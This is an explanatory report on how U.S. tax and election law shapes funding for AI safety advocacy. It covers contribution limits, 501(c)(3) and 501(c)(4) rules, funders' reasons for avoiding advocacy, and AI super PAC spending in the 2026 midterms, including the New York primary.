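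Privacy is a better defense of donor anonymity. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership lists, because members could face retaliation. Nonprofits still rely on that principle. Law360's *IRS Donor Reporting Rule Violates 1st Amendment, Court Told* describes a privacy group's challenge to an IRS donor disclosure rule. Donors in AI policy could face retaliation too. Carson has said that Public First Action's donors include employees of OpenAI and Google. An OpenAI employee who gives to the group helps oppose a super PAC network partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

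Some employees have accepted that risk. Public First's disclosed donors include a Google DeepMind employee who gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee who gave $5,000. Others might have given nothing if they had to be named. The privacy argument is much stronger for an employee giving $5,000 than for someone giving several million dollars, who has more influence over the group and usually less to fear from an employer. Public First Action doesn't publish its donors' names or the size of their gifts, so outsiders can't tell which kind of donor the secrecy mostly protects.

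## Who may give to candidates and political committees

Public First Action could fund its super PACs because it is a 501(c)(4) organization. Private foundations and public charities may not give to super PACs. Federal law also bars contributions from other donors, including most foreign citizens and companies with federal contracts, and it limits how much everyone else may give directly to a candidate.

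### Why charities and foundations cannot fund candidates

A 501(c)(3) organization may lobby a little, but it may not support or oppose any candidate. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* lists contributing to a campaign fund and taking a position for or against a candidate on the organization's behalf as clear violations. Either can lead to the loss of the organization's exemption and a penalty tax. Nonpartisan voter education is legal, so a charity could invite every candidate for a seat to a forum on AI policy. If the questions or the published summary favored one of them, the charity would violate the ban.

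Senator Lyndon Johnson added the ban to a tax bill on the Senate floor in 1954 and compared it to the existing limit on lobbying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity*, he told the Senate that charities lost their exemption for any lobbying, when in fact only substantial lobbying had that effect.

Private foundations also face a tax under section 4945 on spending to influence a specific public election, at the same rates as for lobbying. Foundation money cannot legally reach a candidate through grants to other organizations either, because a charity that receives a general support grant may not do campaign work, and a grant to a 501(c)(4) organization must forbid election spending.

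The five-state rule for nonpartisan voter registration drives, which Congress wrote after the Ford Foundation's drive in Cleveland, comes with further conditions. The IRS's *Influencing elections and carrying on voter registration drives* lists them for the group that runs the drive:

- it is a 501(c)(3) organization that spends at least 85 percent of its income directly on its charitable work;
- leaving out investment income, at least 85 percent of its support comes from the public, government and exempt organizations, and no more than 25 percent from any one exempt organization;
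- investment income is no more than half of its support;
- donors to its drives do not restrict their gifts to particular places or to one election period.

The support figures cover five years. If a registration group raised $4 million a year in gifts and grants, Good Ventures could supply at most $5 million of the $20 million total. This limit is much stricter than the public support test, under which one funder can supply more than two-thirds. Good Ventures also could not direct its money to the one state where an AI bill was at risk of failing. But Bolder Advocacy's *Voter Registration Rules for Private Foundations* (2018) explains that the conditions apply only to grants earmarked for voter registration, so a foundation could give general support to a charity that registers voters in a single state.

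### The court case over the Johnson Amendment

The campaign ban is often called the Johnson Amendment, and churches have fought it for years. In August 2024 two churches and two religious nonprofits, including National Religious Broadcasters, sued the IRS, arguing that the ban violates their freedom of speech and religion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026), the government first defended the ban and then, under a new administration, joined the plaintiffs in asking for a settlement.

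The proposed settlement dates from July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Church Political Speech Leeway Shifts to IRS After Court Ruling* (2026). It would have permanently stopped the IRS from enforcing the ban against the two churches. The government now argued that the ban, properly read, does not cover what a house of worship tells its congregation in connection with religious services.

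A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case on March 31, 2026, without deciding whether the ban is constitutional. Two statutes largely prevent courts from blocking a federal tax in advance, and the judge held that they applied because the ban is a condition of a tax benefit. A church that lost its exemption could still challenge that decision afterwards. The plaintiffs appealed. *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB’s Johnson Amendment Case* (da Silva, 2026), written for the broadcasters' association, reports that the Justice Department asked the appeals court in September to revive the case. The appeal was still pending at the end of that month. The Treasury and the IRS have promised new guidance for religious organizations.

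The settlement and the planned guidance concern only houses of worship, so they do not help an AI policy charity. The Free Speech Fairness Act would help a little by letting any 501(c)(3) organization make campaign statements in the ordinary course of its work if they cost almost nothing. For example, a charity could endorse a candidate in its regular newsletter. Members of Congress have introduced versions of the bill since the mid-2010s, but none has passed.

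The IRS doesn't often enforce the ban on campaign activity by charities. It investigated 205 organizations for alleged violations in fiscal years 2010 to 2017, or about 26 a year, according to figures quoted by the Congressional Research Service. A charity that endorses even one candidate still risks losing its tax exemption and its future donors' deductions.

### Which donors may give

Election law sets its own rules on who may donate. The table shows how those rules apply to federal races, along with the tax rules for charities and 501(c)(4) organizations.

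| Donor | To a candidate's campaign | To a super PAC |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. citizen or permanent resident | Yes, within limits | Yes, without limit |
| Business corporation | No | Yes, without limit |
| Limited liability company taxed as a partnership | Yes, within limits shared with its partners | Yes, without limit |
| Incorporated 501(c)(4) organization | No | Yes, if election work is not its main activity |
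| Charity or private foundation | No | No |
| Federal contractor | No | No |
| Foreign national | No | No |

The ban on corporate contributions covers businesses of every size. *Who can and can't contribute*, guidance from the Federal Election Commission, gives the example of an incorporated "mom and pop" grocery store, whose owner has to give from a personal account. A corporation can, however, set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary gifts and passes them to candidates. A limited liability company taxed as a partnership may give to candidates, but each contribution also counts against the partners' own limits. Wealthy donors who keep their money in such a company, as some philanthropists do, therefore can't use it to exceed their own limits.

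A federal contractor may not give to any federal candidate, party or super PAC. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*, the ban begins when the government asks for bids or opens negotiations, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is finished or the talks end. It does not apply to state and local elections, so Anthropic went further than this rule requires when it promised that its gifts to Public First Action would not be used in those races either.

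Under the regulation in the eCFR, a contractor's employees, officers and shareholders may still give their own money. People who hold a federal contract themselves can't give to federal candidates until the contract ends, even from savings. This applies, for example, to an independent researcher who signs a contract to test AI models for a federal agency, although the researcher's spouse may still give.

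The ban on contributions from foreign nationals matters in AI safety because the field recruits from many countries. It covers federal, state and local elections. Permanent residents (green card holders) and dual citizens of the United States may give, but a researcher on a temporary work visa may not, even after ten years in the country.

Foreign nationals may still volunteer for a campaign without pay, according to the FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017), which adds that in 2004 the commission allowed one to speak at a candidate's events and ask people there to contribute. They may also spend money on policy arguments unrelated to electing anyone. But they may not take part in an organization's decisions about election spending. For example, a British citizen without a green card who directs policy at a 501(c)(4) organization could plan its lobbying but could not take part in any decision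 to fund a super PAC.

### The limits for 2025–2026

The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) gives these limits for an individual donor:

| Recipient | Limit |
|---|---|
| Candidate | $3,500 per election |
| PAC that gives to candidates | $5,000 a year |
| State and local committees of one party | $10,000 a year combined |
| National party committee | $44,300 a year |
| Each special national party account, such as the one for its headquarters | $132,900 a year |
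| Super PAC | None |

A donor could give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 in total for the primary and general elections. According to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), the limit per election had been $3,300, so the total rose by $400. These limits covered elections up to November 3, 2026. The FEC adjusts them for inflation in odd-numbered years, so new ones should follow early in 2027.

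A PAC that has enough donors and supports enough candidates may give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. Anthropic announced a PAC for its employees, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. It could give a candidate at most $10,000 for a primary and a general election, and two employees could together give more than that on their own.

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with candidates. A party can now work with a candidate on an advertisement and pay its full cost. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) predicts that the ruling will shift spending power toward the national parties.

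A donor can give a total of $132,900 a year to a party's national, Senate and House committees. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) stresses that the earmarking rules still stand. If the donor directs the money to a particular candidate, it counts toward the $7,000 limit for that candidate. Otherwise the party chooses whom to help, and it will usually care more about winning seats than about a candidate's views on AI.

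State limits vary widely, and they matter to a donor who wants a state to pass an AI bill. Texas sets no limit on what an individual may give a candidate for its legislature, so the donor with $1 million could give all of it to a few legislators' campaigns. In California, the limit for a legislative candidate in 2025–2026 was $5,900 per election, or $11,800 for a primary and a general election. Some states, including California, also let corporations give to state candidates.

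### Why campaigns prefer hard money

Unlike super PAC money, hard money goes into the campaign's own account, where it can pay for staff, rallies, travel or advertisements. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, says in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* that candidates want their campaigns fully funded before they hope for outside help. An outside group may "do something really dumb", he says, and the candidate can't stop it.

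Opponents can also use outside support against a candidate. When Public First backed Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, his opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires. Donations from individuals leave a candidate less open to that attack, though opponents could still make it if many of the donors work for the same AI company.

Hard money also buys more television time per dollar. In the weeks before an election, federal law requires stations to charge candidates the lowest rate they offer any advertiser for the same kind of slot. Outside groups pay the market price, which is several times as much, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A media analyst told Fortune (2015) that super PACs might be paying triple the candidates' rate, and that this could reach ten times as the election intensified. The rule does not cover online advertisements.

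The discount was in dispute during the 2026 campaign. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had extended it beyond candidates' own campaigns. An appeals court overturned the extension in August, but the Supreme Court let the extension take effect on September 4. Law360's *Justices Let FCC's New Campaign Ad Rates Take Effect* says it covers parties and joint fundraising committees that buy advertisements in coordination with candidates. Super PACs can't coordinate with candidates, so on that account they would still pay full price, although Axios had reported that they would benefit too. On October 8, the Supreme Court blocked a further appeals court order, as Law360's *High Court Puts 4th Circ. Political Ad Rate Ruling On Ice* reports.

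Even candidates who are certain to win want hard money. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with political consultants, explains that members of Congress in safe seats pass it on to colleagues or their party, which earns them goodwill that can later help them win leadership positions. They can't do the same with a super PAC's advertisements.

Hard money is also scarcer. Early in the 2026 campaign, outside groups accounted for almost 65 percent of advertising spending in House races and 61 percent in Senate races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Groups account for over 60 percent of spending*.

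### Why hard money takes many people

Each donor can give a candidate at most $7,000, so a candidate needs at least 143 donors to raise $1 million, however rich they are. Tuna and Moskovitz could together give one candidate at most $14,000. Only the candidate can put $1 million into a federal campaign alone, because the limits don't apply to candidates' own money.

| Gift from each donor | Donors needed for $1 million |
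|---|---|
| $7,000 | 143 |
| $3,500 | 286 |
| $500 | 2,000 |
| $25 | 40,000 |

A rich donor can still give to many candidates, because the Supreme Court struck down the cap on a donor's combined contributions in 2014. Someone with $1 million could give the full $7,000 to each of 142 candidates. That might suit a donor who wants relationships with many members of Congress, but it would do little for one candidate facing a super PAC with millions to spend.

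Astral Codex Ten argues that the best base for hard money is a fairly large group of committed people who can each afford the maximum. It credits much of the success of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, to having such a group. A $25 gift is 1/280 of the $7,000 maximum, and it is hard to organize millions of small donors behind a little-known House candidate. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money, includes thousands of people who give away a tenth of their income. If a thousand of them each gave the maximum, they would raise $7 million. The blog offers this as a reason to organize, but nobody has shown that so many would give.

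The limits tempt rich donors to give through other people, which is a crime. A donor who has already given a candidate the maximum may not pay a friend to give more, and a company may not repay employees for their contributions, whether through bonuses or any other means. Parents can't give through their children either, since minors must decide freely to give and must use their own money. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and willfully passes $25,000 or more through others in one year can go to prison for up to five years and faces a fine of at least three times the amount. For a donor who repaid ten friends for gifts of $7,000 each, the fine would be at least $210,000.

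This has happened close to the AI safety community. Ryan Salame, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pleaded guilty in 2023 to a conspiracy that involved making political contributions in his own name with company money. FTX's founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the company's collapse set back the movement's political work for years. Persuading friends to give their own money is legal, however, and most hard money is raised that way.

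### What AI company employees gave

Anthropic's employees come close to the kind of donor base the blog describes. Transformer searched federal filings and found that they had made 302 donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. The average donor gave just over $12,500, so about 70 people gave. The median donation was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election, and the median donor gave $6,500 in total.

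The main recipients were candidates who had written state AI laws. Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, received $186,000. Scott Wiener, the state senator who led the effort to pass California's AI transparency law, SB 53, received more than $110,000. Together they got about a third of the money. At the legal maximum of $7,000 per donor, Bores's $186,000 would have taken at least 27 donors. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, gave the first $50,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores, but could have given the campaign itself only $7,000.

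OpenAI's employees made 162 donations worth a little over $300,000, about a third of the Anthropic total. Many of the largest donors there also seemed to work on safety. Employees of Google and SpaceX gave millions in the 2024 election, but those companies have far more staff, and the donations were less focused on candidates who might regulate the donors' own industry.

These figures are approximate because Transformer's *AI Policy FEC Tracker* groups donors by the employer names they report. It listed one person's $17,500 of gifts under OpenAI, although that person had left for Anthropic in 2024. The filings also omit donors who gave a campaign less than $200 in total. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose employees also gave to Bores and Wiener. They were free to do so with their own money, regardless of the rules on the grants they manage.

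AI-related super PACs had by then directed about $25 million toward races, roughly 28 times what Anthropic's employees gave. Transformer suggests that hard money may still be AI safety's "secret weapon" because campaigns can use it much more flexibly. That is plausible for a House primary, where $186,000 can pay several staff members for months, but hard money would need a very large advantage per dollar to make up for the whole gap.

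Even with the limits, the three largest Anthropic donors supplied about a third of the total, giving more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000. If the largest donor gave only to candidates' campaigns, the money must have gone to at least 21 candidates.

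## How large funders can pay for advocacy, and why they often do not

Dustin Moskovitz gave $50.7 million to campaigns and political groups in the 2024 election cycle, more than 300 times what the largest donor at Anthropic had given to candidates by March 2026. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (2025) ranks him ninth in the country, using figures from OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics. Forbes put his fortune at $10.6 billion in February 2026, and the foundation rules do not cover his money outside Good Ventures. So if the largest donors in AI safety pay for little AI advocacy, tax law can only partly explain it.

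### Political gifts by Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz had given only about $10,000 to politics before the 2016 election, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles donors and nonprofits. That September, he and Cari Tuna pledged $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump. Fortune (2016) lists $5 million for an environmental group's election fund, $5 million for a super PAC backed by labor unions, and $10 million for Democratic committees, Hillary Clinton's joint fund with the party, and groups such as MoveOn.org.

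The Washington Examiner puts the couple's political giving at $25 million in 2016 and $47 million in 2020. With the 2024 figure, the total for three presidential elections is about $123 million. In 2018, Moskovitz also gave $2 million to a super PAC for Democratic Senate candidates, and Tuna gave $1.2 million to Real Justice PAC, which supports reform-minded candidates for prosecutor.

This money went overwhelmingly to Democrats, and little of it had any obvious connection to AI. Neither of them is publicly known to have made a large gift to an AI super PAC in 2026, though they could have given anonymously to Public First Action.

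Many rich donors fund both charity and politics. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that 44 of the 100 largest political donors in the 2024 cycle, as of that August, were also major charitable donors. Those 44 had given more than $541 million to politics.

### The limited liability company route

Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell, which recommends evidence-backed charities, and became a separate limited liability company in June 2017, under the name Open Philanthropy. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky (2017) explained that a private foundation could have offered its donors a deduction for its running costs. But its staff would have had less freedom to spend time on opportunities outside the 501(c)(3) world, such as investments in companies and gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations. Karnofsky judged that this freedom was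 worth more than the deduction. He also raised the possibility of recommending political contributions, for example to candidates for district attorney who favored criminal justice reform.

Under this plan the company employed the staff but did not make the grants. The staff could recommend that Good Ventures pay for a study, that a 501(c)(4) organization pay for lobbying, or that Moskovitz and Tuna donate to a candidate. Karnofsky still expected the vast majority of the money to go through Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund.

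Donors cannot easily reverse that last step. If Good Ventures handed $10 million back to Moskovitz to give to a super PAC, he would owe a self-dealing tax of 10 percent a year until he returned the money. A donor who takes a personal benefit from a donor-advised fund owes a tax of 125 percent of the benefit's value. *Coming around to political donations*, an essay by a donor who plans to give mainly to candidates, points out that much of the money expected from Anthropic employees is already in donor-advised funds. Those employees can still make political gifts from their salaries or shares they have kept.

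For a very rich donor, the tax cost of keeping money outside a foundation may be small. If a couple already give more than the yearly ceiling on deductions, another dollar given to charity may save them little or no tax, so a dollar given to a 501(c)(4) organization would cost them about the same. They can also give the organization shares without paying capital gains tax on the increase in value, although according to Transformer, this tax advantage does not apply to shares given to a campaign.

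### What Coefficient Giving has paid for

Coefficient's staff have used this freedom, but mostly for other causes. An early Open Philanthropy grant page describes a $2 million grant to the Alliance for Safety and Justice Action Fund to support its lobbying and work on ballot measures. A separate 501(c)(4) organization paid the grant on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

The couple makes such grants through the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) organization led by Tuna. InfluenceWatch calls it their "political arm", though many of its grants pay for policy research or lobbying unrelated to elections. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile based on tax filings, lists grants to groups that campaign for more housing, better treatment of farm animals and policies to reduce drinking in poorer countries. It also lists $3 million for a California ballot initiative on pandemics.

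In the latest year on the list, the fund gave $16.8 million. The largest grant, $6.4 million, went to the Accountable Justice Action Fund, which works on criminal justice and had received $11.5 million the year before. The second largest was $2,948,728 in general support for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which could spend it on lobbying.

Kindora dates these grants to 2025. But Impala, another database of funders, lists the same $16.8 million total for 2024, so the payment to Americans for Responsible Innovation is probably the $3 million grant that Coefficient announced in August 2024, not a second one. Smaller AI grants on the list include $400,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and $100,000 to improve public understanding of AI safety. Together the AI grants come to about $3.8 million, which is a little over a fifth of the fund's spending that year and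 less than 1 percent of the $409 million that Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

A comparable grant since then is harder to find. One donor searched Coefficient's public database for AI policy grants made in 2025 and found only three among 158 AI grants. The search was too narrow, and a reader named five more worth over $1 million each, including grants to the Center for a New American Security and to Global Shield, which campaigns for better preparation for global catastrophes. But all of these seemed to have gone to charities, and nobody in the discussion could name another large grant to a 501(c)(4) organization. The database may also be incomplete.

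Coefficient Giving is expanding its policy work. In July 2026, it announced that Caleb Watney would build a team for U.S. AI policy and oversee government relations (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney previously co-led the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose advocacy arm, IFP Action, had received more than $1.5 million from the Action Fund. He said in the announcement that philanthropy should make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate them. A foundation could pay for all of that. The announcement doesn't mention lobbying campaigns or elections, but it doesn't rule them out.

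Some of Coefficient's staff have made political donations of their own. Transformer's *Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving* counts $95,190 in staff donations to Alex Bores and $71,380 to Scott Wiener. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the U.S. AI policy grants before Watney arrived, gave Wiener's campaign $7,000, the legal maximum. People who work on AI policy grants for a living evidently consider some election work worthwhile, even though little of the money they recommend goes to it.

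### How other large funders are placed

The law restricts some other AI safety funders more than it restricts Moskovitz and Tuna. The table shows what each could legally pay for in the United States.

| Source of money | Status | Lobbying | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's own fortune | U.S. citizens | Yes | Yes |
| Good Ventures | Private foundation | Only through general support and similar grants | No |
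| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | 501(c)(4) organization | Yes | Yes, if not its main activity |
| Jaan Tallinn, main founding donor of the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Estonian citizen | Yes | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | Yes, under U.S. law | No |
| Longview Philanthropy's clients | Varies | Depends on the client and the account | Depends on the client and the account |
| OpenAI Foundation | Public charity | Within a charity's limits | No |

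Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, may pay an American 501(c)(4) organization to lobby for an AI bill, but the ban on foreign money in elections prevents him from funding election work. Vitalik Buterin, the Future of Life Institute's major donor, was born in Russia and grew up in Canada. He faces the same ban unless he becomes a permanent resident or citizen of the United States. A group that accepts money from either donor and also does election work has to keep that money separate from the election work.

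The OpenAI Foundation could spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying under the 501(h) election, but it could also make general support grants to charities that lobby. Its stake in OpenAI is probably a bigger obstacle than the spending limit, since a foundation that owns part of the company would be a strange funder for a campaign to regulate it.

Election money for AI safety therefore has to come from Americans and permanent residents using their own funds, or from companies that are legally allowed to give. Nearly every large funder, however, has some legal way to pay for lobbying.

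### Attention, reputation and partisanship

Moskovitz has explained publicly why he does not fund everything he could. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave several smaller areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and to stop expanding into new causes by default. Moskovitz said that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money, and that he did not want to use them to defend grants he had little conviction about. He also described the couple's national political giving as stressful, partly because he feared retribution.

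Advocacy grants take up a lot of this attention. A research grant that goes badly may produce a weak paper, but a lobbying campaign can make enemies within weeks. Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco, where many people blamed him and his wife for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for Boudin, and the only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that supported Boudin in later years. A public statement helped only a little.

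A legal separation between donor and grantee gives little protection against this kind of blame. Some people suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker, so that others would make the controversial choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his staff told him that critics would still hold the couple responsible. If the staff were right, an independent 501(c)(4) fund for AI advocacy would solve the tax problem, but its donors' reputations would still be at risk.

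The couple's record of giving to Democrats also makes AI advocacy riskier. Most federal AI bills need votes from both parties, and opponents can present any group that takes the couple's money as partisan. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative political group Bull Moose Project, already does this by placing Moskovitz at the center of a donor network with "a regulatory agenda aimed squarely at the Trump administration". The report is an attack and its totals deserve little trust, but a Republican legislator's staff could still read it before a meeting.

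Coefficient's choices made that charge harder to answer. By early 2025 it had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. In October 2025 it reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding a wider range of right-of-center work on AI policy, case by case. The tax rules on such grants had not changed, so the shift must have come from what Good Ventures was willing to support.

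Funders also had new reasons to fear the federal government. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have raised the tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39 percent to 10 percent, but the Senate removed the increase. In September President Trump signed a memorandum directing the IRS to ensure that no tax-exempt organization was directly or indirectly financing political violence. Around the same time, a senior Justice Department official asked several U.S. attorneys' offices for plans to investigate the Open Society Foundations, the grantmaking network founded by George Soros, a major Democratic donor.

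None of these measures concerned AI, but a large funder has more to lose from this scrutiny than a small one. Suppose a $3 million advocacy grant added one percentage point to the chance of an investigation that would stop $1 billion of other grants. The expected loss would be $10 million, more than three times the grant. The one percentage point is invented, and a real investigation might only delay grants. Still, a cautious funder could refuse an advocacy grant it thought excellent, while a donor with no other grants to protect could sensibly make it.

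Donors on the other side of the AI debate also tire of politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million and had planned to give the same again. The law allowed a second gift, but Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that he told staff he no longer planned to make it, calling the matter "so much of a distraction".

### The dispute over legal structure

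Donors have argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One side holds that 501(c)(4) organizations are short of money because of their legal structure. Most foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching programs avoid them, so they depend on individuals. A 2026 post making this case noted that the AI industry had spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the AI safety 501(c)(4) that spent the most had spent $310,000. (This compares a whole industry with a single group, but adding the other safety groups would still leave a large gap.) The post concluded that donors should give 501(c)(4) organizations money they had meant for charities.

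Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, replied that the more important distinction is between research and advocacy. Charities that do advocacy, such as Palisade Research and PauseAI US, can take money from foundations and donor-advised funds. Dickens says they are short of money too, because most big funders dislike advocacy about extinction risk. He names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as an exception. He accepts that 501(c)(4) organizations are at a legal disadvantage but doubts that this explains much of the shortage. He was unsure whether the shortage would last another year.

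The two sides partly agree. The original post already acknowledged that Coefficient can legally fund 501(c)(4) organizations and holds back to protect its reputation. Its author also agreed with Dickens that the line between research and advocacy matters more, but still held that the shortage is worst for 501(c)(4) groups.

Their disagreement can be tested by comparing advocacy charities with 501(c)(4) organizations that want similar policies. If the law were the main obstacle, the charities would be well funded and the 501(c)(4) groups would be short of money. Dickens's examples suggest that both are short of money, which points to funders' preferences as the main obstacle. But the examples cover only a handful of groups, and several of them want to halt or pause advanced AI, a position many funders reject on its merits. A more moderate advocacy charity might raise money easily.

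Coefficient's record in other fields is better evidence for Dickens's view. The Action Fund gave nearly $18 million to one criminal justice group over two years. Those grants had to go through the same legal channel as any grant for AI lobbying, so a funder that can make them can also fund AI lobbying. The structural argument is stronger for smaller funders, which rarely have a 501(c)(4) arm, and for donors whose money is already in a donor-advised fund.

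Fundraising in 2026 is also evidence that 501(c)(4) status does not in itself keep donors away. By the end of June, donors other than Anthropic had given Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organization, at least $60 million. Its organizers told Axios that donations surged in reaction to super PACs attacking candidates who favored AI regulation. Such an organization can raise a lot of money quickly when donors are alarmed, but Public First Action also funds election work, and groups that only lobby may not have benefited.

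### The Center for AI Policy

In May 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) organization in Washington, announced that it would have to close within weeks unless it found new money. It had ten staff, a minimum budget of $1.6 million a year and about $150,000 in the bank. It aimed to persuade Congress to require outside safety audits of the most advanced AI systems and to let a government office block the release of any system whose audit the office found inadequate.

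In under two years, the center held 406 meetings with congressional offices and wrote a complete model bill. Three offices accepted its edits to their own AI bills, though none of those bills passed. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that in 2024 several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour call. But in 2025 the center's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and several smaller grantmakers and donors declined to fund it.

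The center's legal structure did make it harder to raise money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had said that it would limit its funding for 501(c)(4) organizations. Another donor had promised money to a companion charity, which the IRS had not yet approved. Manifund, itself a charity, offered to pass on at least $50,000 if donors on its platform gave that much, but it wasn't sure it could handle the full $400,000 the center was seeking because its budget for grants to 501(c)(4) organizations was limited. The center estimated that a charity could have done about 40 percent of its work, so starting the companion charity earlier might have helped considerably.

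But the center was already a 501(c)(4) organization in 2024, when it raised money easily. Open Philanthropy also had a way to fund it through the Action Fund, whose grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation was large enough to cover the center's minimum budget for almost two years. The center may have lost some smaller gifts because of the law, but the law does not explain why the field's largest funder turned it down.

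Green-Lowe said none of the funders had offered a specific criticism. Some said they had better opportunities, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, and some had heard from others that the center was a poor use of money. Green-Lowe saw the refusals as part of a wider pattern of funders spending too much on research and too little on advocacy. The center also sought stronger policies than most groups. It wanted binding rules, while Americans for Responsible Innovation concentrated on moderate measures, such as money for federal work on voluntary AI standards.

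Others thought the funders might simply have doubted the center. One skeptic warned small donors about adverse selection, meaning that when every major funder has passed on a group, those still being asked for money often know the least about it. Funders have little to gain from publishing their criticisms, so their silence did not mean they had none. The skeptic added that if politics had been the only problem, the large funders could have privately recommended the center to donors who were freer to give. A supporter who had worked with the center replied that its staff were highly competent and well connected. One donor gave $10,000 after thinking about it overnight.

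The skeptic's argument is good, but it would be stronger if large funders usually recommended groups they could not fund themselves. Outsiders can't check how often they do. They also can't tell whether a funder disliked the center's policies or doubted its staff, because the polite refusal would have been the same in both cases. The center did not raise enough money and shut down later in 2025.

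## What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

Some of the funders who turned down the Center for AI Policy had come to doubt that politics was a good way to promote AI safety. Within a year, donors on both sides of the AI debate were betting on politics. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, citing Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

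### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and one set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna. NOTUS also counts the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity among the main donors.

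Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate national rules to replace them. Its super PACs got most of their money from Public First Action, which does not name its donors. Each network runs one super PAC for each party.

The exact amount Leading the Future raised is unclear. In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But in June Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* put Leading the Future's own total at just over $75 million. The larger figure includes advocacy nonprofits, which disclose much less about their finances, and may include money pledged but not yet given. The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

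Public First Action should have raised at least $100 million by then, but it could not spend Anthropic's $40 million on elections. About $28 million had reached the three super PACs by the end of September.

The industry had more money available, yet it spent less on candidates. After the mid-year filings, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* described safety groups as far behind in fundraising. By November 6, according to Gage, industry groups had spent $27.9 million on federal races and groups that favor stricter rules had spent $44.4 million. (These figures come from Transformer's tracker and add up to $72.3 million, not $79 million, probably because the two trackers count different groups.)

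The $44.4 million total includes several groups outside Public First. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and 501(c)(4) organization. Tomorrow Together, a super PAC run by Democratic campaign veterans, attacks candidates it considers too close to the AI industry. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, set up another super PAC, You Can Push Back.

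### The New York primary

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million (42%) went to ads and mail for or against one candidate, Alex Bores.

Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman, once worked for the data company Palantir. His RAISE Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the primary would almost certainly decide the seat. Leading the Future targeted Bores the next month, warning in an early ad of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" if laws like his spread.

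Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and other safety super PACs brought the total on his side to $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores also had hard money, including $186,000 from Anthropic employees by the end of March, about one-eightieth of what Public First spent.

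Both networks thought their ads were working. When they had spent a combined $2.55 million, each shared a private poll with Transformer. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Public First's poll had Bores in the lead and Leading the Future's did not.

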